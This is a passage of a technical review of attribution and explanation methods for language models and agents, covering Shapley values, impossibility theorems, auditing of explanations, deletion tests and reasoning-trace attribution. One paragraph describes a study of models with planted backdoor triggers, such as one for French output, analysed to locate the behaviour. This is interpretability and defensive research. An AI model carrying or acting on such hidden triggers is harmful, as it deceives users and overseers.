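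*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the same reasoning to teams of agents. It points out that if every agent has a clone, removing any one agent changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives the whole team no credit. In a case without clones, leave-one-out gave three agents scores of 0, 8 and 0, while the reference scores were 3, 11 and 0. Shapley values avoid the zeros but hide the redundancy. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves this with two identical models, which each receive ½ even though either could be removed.

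The interaction, in the last row of the table, does distinguish the three agents. It is the output with both pieces, minus the output with each piece alone, plus the output with neither. It is negative when the pieces can replace each other and positive when both are required. Measuring it takes only four runs for one pair, but 98 sentences make 4,753 pairs, and larger groups can interact too. Pramanik and colleagues derive a related condition for tokens: adding up their separate effects is accurate when the interactions between them are small.

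### Facts that appear more than once

Long documents and agents' histories can state the same fact in several places. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a report in which 92 percent of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The figure appears in a chart and in the text on page 7, and again in a chart and a sentence on page 34. For 19.5 percent of the questions about long PDFs in the paper's main sample, a required fact was also stated somewhere that the test's annotators had not marked.

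The team then took questions that four models had answered correctly with a copy of the fact in the input. When they masked only the marked location, 76 to 94 percent of the answers stayed correct, compared with 20 to 53 percent when they masked every copy they had found. So for 41 to 56 percent of the correct answers, masking one location left the answer correct even though it depended on the fact. Each model had only 25 to 32 correct answers. Every input also contained a copy by design, so the percentages apply to cases where facts repeat and don't measure how often removal tests fail overall.

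ContextCite, which fits a linear model to random removals, behaved much as the Shapley row of the table suggests. With a copy present, the marked passage scored about a third as high as a marked passage did when the fact appeared only once. All the copies together scored about as high as the single passage had.

The practical remedy is to mask all copies of the fact together. Yuan and colleagues used a model to search for them, and masking the copies it found cut the share of surviving answers from 76–86 percent to 32–38 percent in three models. This tests whether the answer depends on the fact, but if passages A and B both state it, no combination of masking A, B or both can show which one the model used.

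### What the scores alone can establish

In the table, Shapley values and integrated gradients are ½ for all three agents, so neither score shows whether removing a piece would stop the cancellation. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a much more general version of this result for any attribution method that is complete and linear, including these two.

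Completeness is the adding-up property of integrated gradients, with an average over a set of baseline inputs in place of a single baseline:

Σ φⱼ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

Linearity means that the scores for a sum of functions equal the sum of the scores for each function. If a model's output is a sum of functions, one for each input feature, then each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Developers often cite both properties as reasons to trust a method.

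The theorem treats the use of an explanation as a hypothesis test. Someone has a yes-or-no question about how the model behaves near the actual input, such as whether raising an applicant's income a little would change a loan decision, or whether the model responds to a feature it ought to ignore. A rule looks at the attribution scores and answers yes or no. Its sensitivity is the probability that it correctly answers yes, in the worst case over all models for which yes is correct. Its specificity is the same for no. For every possible rule, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

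sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Someone who ignores the scores and answers yes with probability p has sensitivity p and specificity 1 − p, which add up to 1. So in the worst case, the scores are no better than guessing.

An example with a single feature shows why. Two agents decide whether to cancel a ticket based only on when it was bought. A customer bought hers six hours ago, and the baseline is a set of purchases spread evenly over the last 72 hours.

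- **Agent A** cancels with probability 0.9 if the purchase is less than 24 hours old, and never otherwise. Its average over the baseline is 0.9 × 24/72 = 0.3.
- **Agent B** cancels with probability 0.9 if the purchase is between 5 and 7 hours old or between 50 and 72 hours old, and never otherwise. Those ranges also cover 24 hours, so its average is 0.3 too.

Completeness requires the purchase time to receive a score of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 for both agents. If the customer had bought the ticket 12 hours ago, agent A would still cancel but agent B wouldn't. A rule that uses only the score must predict that the agent would still cancel with the same probability p in both cases, although that prediction is correct only for agent A.

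The general proof also starts with two models that behave differently near the input and adjusts them elsewhere until their scores match. Linearity allows the models to be adjusted one feature at a time, so the argument extends to any number of features.

Two conditions make the adjustment possible. The class of models has to include functions that bend in several places, as ordinary neural networks easily do. The baseline also has to reach beyond the neighbourhood in question, because the adjustment is made outside it. Text fits this set-up less neatly than purchase times do, because a word can't change by a small amount. But for sentences that are either present or absent, the table shows the same thing without needing a neighbourhood.

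The theorem describes the worst case, and a network that someone would deploy might behave more sensibly than agent B. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested trained networks, and found that inferences from SHAP (a widely used family of Shapley methods) and integrated gradients were often close to guessing there too. These results don't show that the scores are useless for every network and every question.

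Integrated gradients aren't reliably complete on some large models. Nguyen tested a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. The choice of subnetworks can switch abruptly as the input moves from the baseline to its real value, and the scores then fail to add up to the change in output. Holding the choice fixed reduced the gap substantially. The theorem technically doesn't cover scores with a large gap, but those scores also lose the meaning that completeness gave them.

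### Asking the model directly

The impossibility result is about what people can infer from the scores alone. Bilodeau and colleagues show that people can answer a precise question by running the model on many nearby inputs and looking at the outputs. For an agent, a query can be as simple as moving the purchase time back three days, which takes one more forward pass.

The theorem doesn't apply to leave-one-out because leave-one-out isn't complete. Its scores add up to 0 for the first agent in the table and 2 for the second, although the output rose by 1 in both cases. It also queries the model directly, so it correctly measures what happens to the output when one piece is removed and everything else stays. The theorem doesn't apply to removing every copy of a fact, swapping one token for another or moving a date, for the same reason. Each of these tests measures only the effect of the change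 it makes.

A plain gradient isn't complete either. It is accurate for small enough changes, but real edits to text are rarely that small.

A method that the theorem doesn't cover can still give scores that aren't useful. For example, an ordinary linear model fitted to the four combinations of the two pieces in the table gives each piece a weight of ½ for all three agents, just as Shapley values do. Leemann, Fastowski and Pfeiffer (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, prove that transformers can't represent the linear or additive models on which many attribution methods rely. Roughly, attention weights have to add up to one, so a new token takes weight away from the others and its effect can't just be added to theirs. They propose a different simple model with a softmax built in. Their result rules out an exact match, but an additive model may still approximate a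 particular output well.

Another response is to give up completeness. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls completeness overly restrictive and keeps only linearity. It builds its scores from simple on-off functions whose explanation is uncontroversial. The theorem does not apply to such a method, but its users still need evidence about which questions they can answer with the scores.

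### How simple the model has to be

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) extends the negative results beyond complete and linear methods. Before seeing an explanation, a person can narrow down the possible models using the known prediction and anything else they know about the model. The explanation then rules out the models that would have produced a different explanation. The paper calls the explanation informative if the remaining models can produce fewer patterns of predictions than before on some random samples of other inputs. If they can still produce every pattern that was possible before, the person has learned nothing about how the model treats other cases.

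By this definition, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function. For example, if a straight line has tiny wiggles, the slope at one point might come from a wiggle, so it isn't a reliable guide to the slope of the line. SHAP scores are uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. These negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, even when the provider is honest and computes every score exactly.

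The positive results depend on limits to the model's complexity. Gradients become informative if the person knows limits on the slope and on how fast it can change, and SHAP becomes informative if the tree has a known maximum depth. These proofs concern tables of numbers, and Günther and colleagues leave text and language models to future work. Language models are complex functions, so the same difficulty probably applies to them, but these theorems don't prove that it applies to agents.

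The definition is also strict, because an explanation counts as informative only if it rules out some behaviour with certainty. An engineer who thinks agent B is extremely unlikely may reasonably learn something from a score that is uninformative under this definition. Günther and colleagues accept that explanations can help find bugs, and their warning is mainly about high-stakes decisions.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes supplying the missing information on a card that accompanies the explanation. In its example, a loan applicant is told that she would qualify if she opened a savings account and saved 100 Deutschmarks. The card adds that this holds for any larger amount too, as long as she doesn't open a checking account, and that a change of job might alter the decision. For the airline's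 agent, the card would give the range of purchase times over which the cancellation still happens. Finding that range requires querying the model again or analysing it, so the card can't be written from the attribution map alone.

Redundancy causes a separate problem when developers retrain a model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can simultaneously reflect each trained model, stay the same across retraining and put every feature in order. Attribution scores for two versions of a model that perform equally well may rank the same two features in opposite orders, and each ranking can be correct for its own version.

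### Checking a provider's explanations from outside

All of this assumes the scores are what the provider says they are. A provider who controls both the model and the explanation method can supply misleading explanations.

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) examines how much data an outside auditor would need to catch explanations that don't match the model. The auditor receives n randomly drawn cases, with the model's decision and the explanation for each, but can't inspect the model or choose its inputs. Each explanation gives a region around the case and a simple rule meant to predict the model's decisions inside that region. For instance, an airline might explain a cancellation by saying that its agent cancels all basic economy tickets less than 24 hours old.

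An explanation fails if its rule disagrees with the model on more than a chosen fraction γ of the cases in its region. To estimate what share of all explanations fail, the auditor needs other cases that fall in the same regions. The difficulty therefore depends on the locality λ, the share of all cases that the smallest region contains. If one conversation in twenty concerns a recently bought basic economy ticket, λ is 0.05 for that explanation, and 10,000 random conversations will include about 500 that test the rule. If the region contains one conversation in a billion, the auditor will almost certainly never see a second one.

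Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that no clever use of the data gets around this. For every auditor there is a model and a set of explanations for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time, if the number of cases is no more than

n = c₀ / (ε λ^(1 − c₁ε))

where ε is the larger of the two errors the auditor is willing to tolerate and c₀ and c₁ are constants. For small ε, this means that the data needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. They also describe an auditor that succeeds with a number of cases of the order of 1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²), ignoring logarithmic factors, where ε₁ and ε₂ are the two tolerances. Its dependence on λ is nearly the same, so locality really is what sets the cost.

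Regions tend to be tiny when inputs have many dimensions. In one example, the data lie on three concentric spheres, with one label for the inner and outer spheres and another for the middle one. If the region is a ball, any linear explanation of a point on the outer sphere either disagrees with the model on at least a sixth of the region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data in d dimensions. With only 20 dimensions, that is less than one case in a billion. A larger region would be easier to audit, but a linear explanation can't follow the curve of the spheres.

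The theorems are about yes-or-no decisions on numerical inputs, and they don't cover Shapley values, which specify neither a region of inputs where they apply nor a rule for predicting decisions in other cases. Attribution maps for agents usually lack both too. An auditor who receives only a map and the action has no prediction to compare with the agent's other decisions, so pooling thousands of maps may not help much.

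Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to the model. Their lower bound applies to an auditor who has to wait for relevant cases to turn up. An auditor who can rerun the agent with a different purchase time can create the relevant case. Even then, an explanation that closely matches the model could still mislead in some other way.

Cryptography offers a partial alternative when the provider wants to keep the model secret. With *ExpProof* (2025), the provider commits to a set of weights and proves, without revealing them, that an explanation came from running an agreed method on those weights. This prevents the provider from inventing an explanation, but it can't make the agreed method informative. A correctly computed Shapley value of ½ would pass the check for all three agents in the table.

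## Tests that delete text or plant a known cause

A correctly computed attribution map doesn't by itself show whether the highest-scoring text was the text that mattered. To test this, researchers mainly either delete that text and measure how much the output changes, or plant a known cause of the output and check whether it gets a high score.

### Scoring a map by deletion

Let r be the set of pieces with the highest scores, such as the top two or the top 20 percent. Two measures compare the output's probability with and without them:

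comprehensiveness = p(y | x) − p(y | x without r)

sufficiency = p(y | x) − p(y | r alone)

If the output depended on r, deleting r should lower the output's probability a lot, and deleting everything else should lower it very little. So a good map has high comprehensiveness (the first drop) and, despite the name, low sufficiency (the second). *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) credits ERASER, a 2020 benchmark, with making both measures standard.

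Both measures depend on the size of r. A deletion curve avoids that choice by removing the pieces one after another, highest score first, and recording the probability p_k after k deletions. The area under the curve is the average:

area = (1/N) × (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N)

A smaller area is better because it means the probability fell early. Many papers call this measure RISE, and a variant, MAS, adds a penalty when the sizes of the scores don't match the sizes of the changes in probability. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also describes the reverse test, an insertion curve, which starts from an empty or blurred input and adds the highest-scoring pieces back first.

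Here are deletion curves for two maps of the airline agent's decision to cancel. The rest of the history stays in place, and the probabilities are invented. Map 1 has the leave-one-out order, which is the "yes", the agent's question, the customer's request, and then the purchase time. Map 2 reverses this order.

| Pieces deleted | Map 1 | Map 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
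| 2 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Area (average of the last four) | 0.07 | 0.44 |

Map 1 scores much better. Its top two pieces have a comprehensiveness of 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 and a sufficiency of 0.90 − 0.82 = 0.08, both good. Its top piece alone has a comprehensiveness of 0.75 but a poor sufficiency of 0.87, because a "yes" with no mention of cancelling has almost no effect on its own.

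Map 1 also had an advantage because it was made by deleting text, which is how the test works. Like leave-one-out, the test misses text that would matter only if it were changed, not deleted, so a map that ranks the purchase time first can score badly even though that ranking is defensible.

### Broken sentences

Deleting text leaves an input unlike anything the model saw in training. If the probability of the model's original output falls, the cause may be the missing information or the broken sentence.

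Basu and Chakraborty deal with this by comparing each map with chance. They keep the top 20 percent of tokens, remove the rest and compute how much of the prediction survives:

retention = [s(kept) − s(empty)] / [s(full) − s(empty)]

Here, s is the model's score for its original answer. They then repeat this with 50 random token sets of the same size. The map's win rate is the share of those sets that it beats.

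In their example, a model classifies "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78, against 0.50 for an empty input. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the score is 0.72, so the retention is 0.22/0.28 = 0.79, and the win rate is 92 percent. With the same attribution map, filling the gaps with words from other reviews instead of closing them lowers the score to 0.61, the retention to 0.39 and the win rate to 68 percent.

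Basu and Chakraborty ran both the deletion and replacement versions on seven open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and four classification tasks. The results differed most for Llama 3.2's attention maps on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, where the win rate was 86.4 percent with deletion and 42.6 percent with replacement. For Qwen 2.5's attention maps on the same task, the win rate was about 77 percent with either version, which is much better evidence. On long film reviews, replacement usually gave the higher win rate, probably because deleting four fifths of a long review damages it so badly. However, the replacement words can carry signals that compete with the ones under test.

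With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method had win rates below 50 percent. Basu and Chakraborty call these explanations worse than random, which is a little strong, since most of the 18 lay between 40 and 50 percent. Still, a method that can't beat random tokens isn't much use. Such failures are easy to miss without the random comparison. In a separate test on the reasoning steps of ten large models, removing the top-scoring steps on a news-classification task gave Llama 70B a high comprehensiveness of 0.96 but a win rate of only 36 percent, because removing almost any steps would have done as much damage.

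The win rates had no detectable relation to how well a map matched the words people had marked as important. The correlation was below 0.04 for each of three models, although samples of about 400 may have been too small to detect a weak one. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that how plausible an explanation seems to people doesn't show how faithfully it reflects the model's reasoning.

### Maps that keep more text

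Soft-NC and Soft-NS, which Zhao and Shan proposed in 2024, are gentler versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They use the attribution scores as probabilities. If a token has a score of 0.8, the Soft-NS test keeps its embedding with probability 0.8 and otherwise sets it to zero. The Soft-NC test does the opposite and keeps it with probability 0.2. Each test then measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved, using the Hellinger distance H, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap:

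Soft-NS = max(0, H₀ − H_keep) / H₀

Soft-NC = H_remove / H₀

H₀ is the distance when every embedding is zero. Higher is better on both measures.

However, the scores determine how many tokens are kept as well as which ones. The expected share of tokens kept is the average score, so a method that gives every token a high score keeps most of the text in the Soft-NS test. The output then barely changes, which makes the method look good.

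Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, measured the effect on film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B. Random scores came second out of eight on Soft-NS:

| Map | Words kept, on average | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM (Huang and Chan's own method) | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
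| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value zeroing (blanks one token at a time) | 8 | 0.032 |

Their correction raises all of a map's scores to a power α, chosen so that every map has the same average score π. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25, 0.01 and 0.01 have an average of 0.27. With α = ½ they become 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, which average 0.4, and the order of the tokens stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve.

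With equal budgets, random scores fell to last on sufficiency for both of the main models. On comprehensiveness, they still beat three of the eight real methods on one model and two on the other. On a set of short film reviews, most methods beat random scores only when π was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan leave open whether the models need that much context to do the task or the methods rank the top tokens in the wrong order.

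Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, but on one of them it would have finished behind plain attention without a single set of yes-or-no questions. The values on that set were several times higher than on the others, so it largely decided that model's average. Pramanik and colleagues compared HETA with other methods on the uncorrected measures, so part of any difference they found may come from how much text each map kept.

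### Older findings and newer models

Most well-known criticisms of attribution maps come from studies of small networks or image models. Researchers have retested only some of them on decoder models, the transformers that generate text from left to right and underlie nearly all current LLMs.

The debate over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions began in 2019. As Shilpika and colleagues recount, Jain and Wallace found that the weights often correlated weakly with other measures of importance, and that very different weights could lead to similar predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that the answer depends on how one defines and tests an explanation. Both pairs worked mainly with recurrent networks, which had far fewer attention weights to combine than a modern transformer.

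The way attention weights are combined strongly affects the result. In *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B 350 questions whose answers appear word for word in a short passage, and checked whether each method ranked the answer's tokens highly. A perfect ranking would score 1, and random scores got 0.113. Attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers, got 0.147, barely better than random. The paper's own method, MACS, takes the strongest head's weight in each layer and multiplies those instead. It got 0.601, ahead of AttnLRP at 0.565, though AttnLRP was slightly ahead on a deletion test. All of these figures overstate how well the methods would work in practice, because each comes from the step of the response at which the method did best, and someone who didn't already know the answer couldn't pick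 out that step.

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a different kind of check in 2018. If you replace a network's trained weights with random numbers, or retrain it on shuffled labels, the map should change. A map that stays the same, such as one that always highlights every number in the airline's conversation, can't be showing what the model learned. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method for images, failed the check with random weights. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls both checks necessary but not sufficient. A method that converted the model's weights into random shading, for example, would pass without explaining anything.

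Two recent papers apply the random-weights check to image models. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), one method's maps hardly changed after random weights replaced the trained ones in a network's last three layers. The rank correlation between the old and new maps was about 1.00. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), the result depended heavily on the measure of similarity. One map kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, which suggests that the method failed the check, but only 10.9 percent of its top-scoring patches were the same, about what chance would give. Neither result settles how maps of language models would do on this check.

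Bastings and colleagues planted a known cause by adding shortcuts to text-classification training data, so that particular words indicated the label. They trained a recurrent network and BERT (an older transformer that classifies text rather than writing it) on this data, then checked whether each attribution method ranked those words first. Some popular versions of the methods did badly even on simple shortcuts.

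*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied newer models with planted triggers, including one for French output, but it scored features inside the network rather than words in the prompt. In a late layer of an 8-billion-parameter model, three features were among the 20 highest-scoring on 92, 92 and 68 percent of prompts. The paper uses this case to argue for keeping attribution and intervention separate, because a late feature can score highly by helping to produce French words even if changing it doesn't control the planted behaviour.

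Methods also disagree with each other. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites Krishna and colleagues' finding that the median rank correlations between methods were below 0.5. Some of this disagreement is harmless, since methods that compute different things should give different results. For the same customer message, leave-one-out gave a score of 0 and Shapley values gave ½, and both were correct. A bigger concern for users is that the choice of test can change which method scores better. For Llama 3.2 on the sentence task, Basu and Chakraborty reported win rates with deletion of 86.4 percent for attention and 83.7 percent for gradients. With replacement, the win rates were 42.6 percent for attention and 83.4 percent for gradients.

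### Needles in haystacks

Planting the cause in the prompt takes much less compute than retraining a model. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) hid the sentence "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" in a long stretch of unrelated text and asked the model for the password. After checking that the answer was right, they computed the hit ratio, which is the share of the total attribution that falls on the password sentence, the system prompt and the question.

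At 1,000 tokens, AT2 was the best existing method, with a hit ratio of 20 to 22 percent on three models. It learns how much weight to give each attention head. At 10,000 tokens, the team tested two of those models, and AT2's hit ratio fell to 5.6 and 5.0 percent. Every other existing method did worse. So well over 90 percent of the attribution went to text unrelated to the password.

AT2's hit ratio of 5.6 percent at 10,000 tokens on Mistral 7B may understate how well it found the password, because tiny scores on thousands of other tokens add up. If every token had the same score, the hit ratio would be 0.72 percent. AT2's ratio is nearly eight times that, whereas at 1,000 tokens it was less than three times the equal-score ratio for that length. The password may well have ranked near the top in both cases.

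Zhang and colleagues' own pruning test suggests that the rankings are useful. They deleted the lowest-scoring tokens from long question-answering prompts and measured how often Qwen3-14B still answered correctly. With half the tokens deleted, accuracy was 81.2 percent using AT2 scores and 45.5 percent using a baseline that scored all tokens equally. With 95 percent deleted, accuracy was 36.2 percent with AT2 and zero with the baseline. I would trust such scores for choosing which half of a prompt to drop, but not for measuring how much of an answer came from each part of the prompt.

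Zhang and colleagues also propose their own method, attention bias optimisation. It adds an adjustable bias to the model's attention to each token, searches for the biases that make the answer most probable, and uses those biases as the scores. Its hit ratio at 10,000 tokens was about 15 percent.

A planted sentence is unusually easy to find. It appears once, it contains invented words that the model can't know from training, and the answer copies it directly. It also looks out of place, so a program that flagged odd sentences would pass the test without examining the model. The causes of an agent's actions are rarely like this. The airline's agent may know the 24-hour rule from training, its history may mention the cancellation three times, and the rule matters only in combination with the purchase time. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their test mainly covers retrieval and suggest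 extending it to reasoning and dialogue. A method that passes may still miss natural causes, although failing such an easy test is evidence that the method is unreliable.

### When the model reasons first

If an agent reasons before it acts, the reasoning trace can take most of the attribution. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen-3 8B follow a chain of variables (X1 = 5, X2 = X1 and so on) through filler text. The model answered correctly both directly and after reasoning. Its own tokens took about 80 percent of the attribution when it answered directly and over 90 percent when it reasoned first. The recovery rate, the share of key input tokens that rank in the top tenth of the input by attribution, fell from 26 percent to below 10 percent. A random ranking would recover 10 percent on average, so attribution after reasoning was no better than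 chance at finding the chain.

These figures come from a single example, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how large it usually is. The paper also attributes them to AttnLRP in one place and to a removal method in another. The abstract of Pan and colleagues' version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, repeats the general claim but gives no new percentages.

High scores for the trace aren't necessarily a mistake. If the trace ends with "X3 = 5", the model may only have to copy the 5. But someone who wants to know which part of the input led to the answer has to go back another step, and Pan and colleagues' method, FlashTrace, does this by repeating the attribution:

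1. Attribute the final answer or action to everything before it. Some of the score goes to the input and a fraction ρ₀ goes to the trace.
2. Take the trace as the new target, weighting each of its tokens by the score it has just received.
3. Attribute this weighted target to everything before it. Again some of the score goes to the input and a fraction ρ₁ stays in the trace.
4. Multiply the new input scores by ρ₀ and add them to the first ones. Repeat if necessary.

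In symbols, where w₀, w₁ and w₂ are the input scores from successive passes:

final score = w₀ + ρ₀ × w₁ + ρ₀ × ρ₁ × w₂ + …

Suppose the airline's agent writes "bought this morning, so the 24-hour rule allows it" before it cancels, and two passes give these invented scores:

| | First pass | Second pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase time | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.45 = 0.41 |
| Rest of the input | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.27 |
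| Reasoning trace | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.32 left over |

The purchase time goes from almost nothing to the largest single score, because the trace passed its content on.

Within each pass, FlashTrace adds up the vectors at all the target positions and estimates how much smaller the sum would be without a given token's contribution. Treating the target as one unit saves time. FlashTrace took under 20 seconds on a target of 5,000 tokens, while the next fastest method took over 38 minutes.

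On chains of variables, FlashTrace recovered 51 to 76 percent of the key tokens, and no other method recovered more than 26 percent. When the prompt hid eight separate facts to retrieve, FlashTrace recovered only 7.5 percent, less than a random ranking would. Pan and colleagues used prompts of about 1,000 tokens for these tests, which is short for an agent's history.

FlashTrace beat the other methods on the deletion measure, but that result is harder to credit to its recursion back through the trace. On MoreHopQA, a set of questions that need several steps, the area under the deletion curve (lower is better) was 0.127 with no recursion, 0.128 with one extra pass and 0.133 with three, so recursion made no real difference on this measure.

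### Adding up every path

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) introduces CAGE, a framework that traces a prompt's influence on the output through the sentences the model generates along the way. CAGE can use almost any attribution method to score how much each generated sentence depends on every earlier sentence, including the model's own. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the scores leading into each sentence add up to one. These scores form a graph whose arrows run from earlier sentences to later ones. To find a prompt sentence's total influence, CAGE multiplies the scores along each path from that sentence to the output and adds the products.

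For example, suppose the cancellation gets 0.3 from the customer's "yes" and 0.7 from a sentence in the trace, "The purchase falls within the limit." That sentence gets 0.6 from the purchase time and 0.4 from an earlier sentence in the trace, which restates the 24-hour rule and gets its full score of 1 from the policy. The totals are:

- the customer's "yes": 0.30
- the purchase time: 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42
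- the policy: 0.7 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.28

A map that left out the trace would show only the "yes". If A is the table of direct scores and I is the identity matrix, A(I − A)⁻¹ gives the totals for all sentences at once.

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with the same attribution methods applied directly to the prompt. They used five methods, two models, two sets of tasks and two deletion measures, RISE and MAS. CAGE did better in all 40 comparisons, with an average improvement of 11 percent, and in all 40 further comparisons on mathematics problems. It also did better in 17 of 20 tests of whether the scores covered the sentences needed to solve a problem.

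Such a consistent result is unlikely to be luck, but it is weaker evidence than 40 separate confirmations would be, because the comparisons reuse the same models and questions, and MAS includes RISE. Some of the margins are also tiny, such as 0.184 against 0.185. The test replaces deleted sentences with a token that normally marks the end of a text, which is very unnatural in the middle of a prompt. A comparison with random deletions would help show how much this affects the results.

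Setting negative scores to zero also removes from the graph any policy sentence that made the agent less likely to cancel, although an auditor might care about that sentence most. Walker and Ewetz argue that keeping negative scores would make the totals unstable, and their results got worse when they did so.

*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) independently tested FlashTrace on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images as well as text. On one set of questions, FlashTrace had a deletion area of 0.204 when both images and text were tested, slightly better than AttnLRP's 0.219. AttnLRP was slightly ahead when only the image was tested. Yuan, Wang and colleagues argue that following a few steps misses evidence that reaches the answer by many weak routes. In their example, a police officer's cap ranked 164th of 176 image patches by direct attribution, 51st along the strongest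 path and 2nd when the calculation included every path. Their own method, VTRACE, adds up all paths much as CAGE does, and had a deletion area of 0.180.

### Dependence and the route to the output

Multiplying scores along a path assumes that influence carries through from one step to the next, and it may not. Suppose the agent's trace reads "She bought the ticket at 9:10, so she can cancel." Changing the purchase time to 9:40 would change that sentence, and changing the sentence could change the action. But the agent would still cancel a ticket bought at 9:40. To test whether the action depends on the purchase time, it is therefore necessary to change the time and let the agent write a new trace.

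In the FlashTrace deletion tests, Pan and colleagues delete parts of the prompt and measure the probability of the original trace and answer together. Deleting the purchase time could sharply lower that probability by making the words "at 9:10" very improbable, even if the cancellation remained just as likely.

Rerunning the agent would fix that problem, but it still wouldn't show how the network reached its decision. An agent that subtracts times and one that compares dates both need the purchase time, so they could have identical deletion curves for a ticket bought this morning. Basu and Chakraborty therefore call what they measure behavioural faithfulness, and Walker and Ewetz describe CAGE as an abstraction "rather than a direct interpretation of the model's internal computation".

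In one of Walker and Ewetz's examples, a model lists three facts from a prompt, and CAGE gives weight to the first fact when explaining the second and third. They interpret this as the model tracking what it has already listed to avoid repetition. That may be right, but CAGE passes weight back through any earlier sentence with a positive score, so the first fact would also get weight if the model had only copied the format of its first item. Replacing that item with a different fact in the same format, then checking whether the model goes on to list the original fact, would help distinguish the two explanations.

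## Attribution tested on recorded agent runs

Nearly all the tests so far used one prompt and one answer, but agent runs are longer. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed agent failures whose inputs averaged 12,374 tokens, compared with 54 for a set of ordinary writing instructions. An agent's input also comes from several sources, and the agent's own messages repeat much of what the others supplied.

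One tool call can also depend on several parts of the context, so there is no single right answer to what caused the whole call. The airline's agent could cancel because of the policy and the customer's "yes", but it copied K7Q2MD from her first message.

Researchers usually test attribution on recorded agent runs by having people or language models label one step as the cause of an action, then checking whether a method ranks that step first. A high score shows that the method agrees with a labeler who has read the log, but it doesn't show that the action depended on the step.

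### Revealing the history one step at a time

Qian and colleagues show the model the history piece by piece, in the order in which it happened. After each step C_i, they read off the log-probability of a_T, the action that the agent eventually took. The step's score is its gain:

ψ_i = log p(a_T | C₁, …, C_i)

g_i = ψ_i − ψ_i₋₁

Here is the calculation for the airline agent's decision to cancel, with invented log-probabilities. The last column repeats the leave-one-out scores from the earlier example.

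| Text added | Log-probability of *cancel* | Gain | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy | −6.0 | | |
| The customer's request | −3.0 | **3.0** | 0.1 |
| The purchase time | −2.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| The agent's question | −1.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| The customer's "yes" | −0.1 | 1.8 | **1.8** |

The request has the largest gain because it was the first text to mention cancelling. Its leave-one-out score is tiny because the agent's question mentions cancelling too. The "yes" gets 1.8 from both methods. They always agree on the last step before an action, because removing that step leaves exactly the same text as not having revealed it yet.

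Unlike a Shapley value, the gain uses only the order in which the pieces arrived. It therefore takes little compute, but it gives more credit to the step where information first appears than to later steps that repeat it.

Qian and colleagues then score the sentences inside the steps with the largest gains. In the formulas, C is the history up to and including the chosen step, and s is a sentence in that step:

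Drop(s) = log p(a_T | C) − log p(a_T | C without s)

Hold(s) = log p(a_T | s alone) − log p(a_T | C)

The drop is a leave-one-out score, the hold measures how well the sentence does by itself, and the sentence's score is the sum of the two. If the log-probability of the action is −3 with C, −5 without the sentence and −4 with the sentence alone, the drop is 2, the hold is −1 and the score is 1. Because log p(a_T | C) cancels out of the sum, the score compares the sentence alone (−4) with everything except the sentence (−5). C also stops at the chosen step, so the score doesn't reflect later text that may have repeated or overruled the sentence.

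In one run tested by Qian and colleagues, the agent is a family's financial assistant with instructions to be extremely frugal. The user ignores its advice to look for something cheaper, buys an expensive gaming laptop, and reports a month later that the laptop has helped earn $800. When the user asks about a $1,000 ergonomic chair, the agent recommends it. The report about the laptop had the highest attribution score of any step, and the sentence about earning $800 had the highest score within that report. Qian and colleagues conclude that a single past success mainly drove the recommendation.

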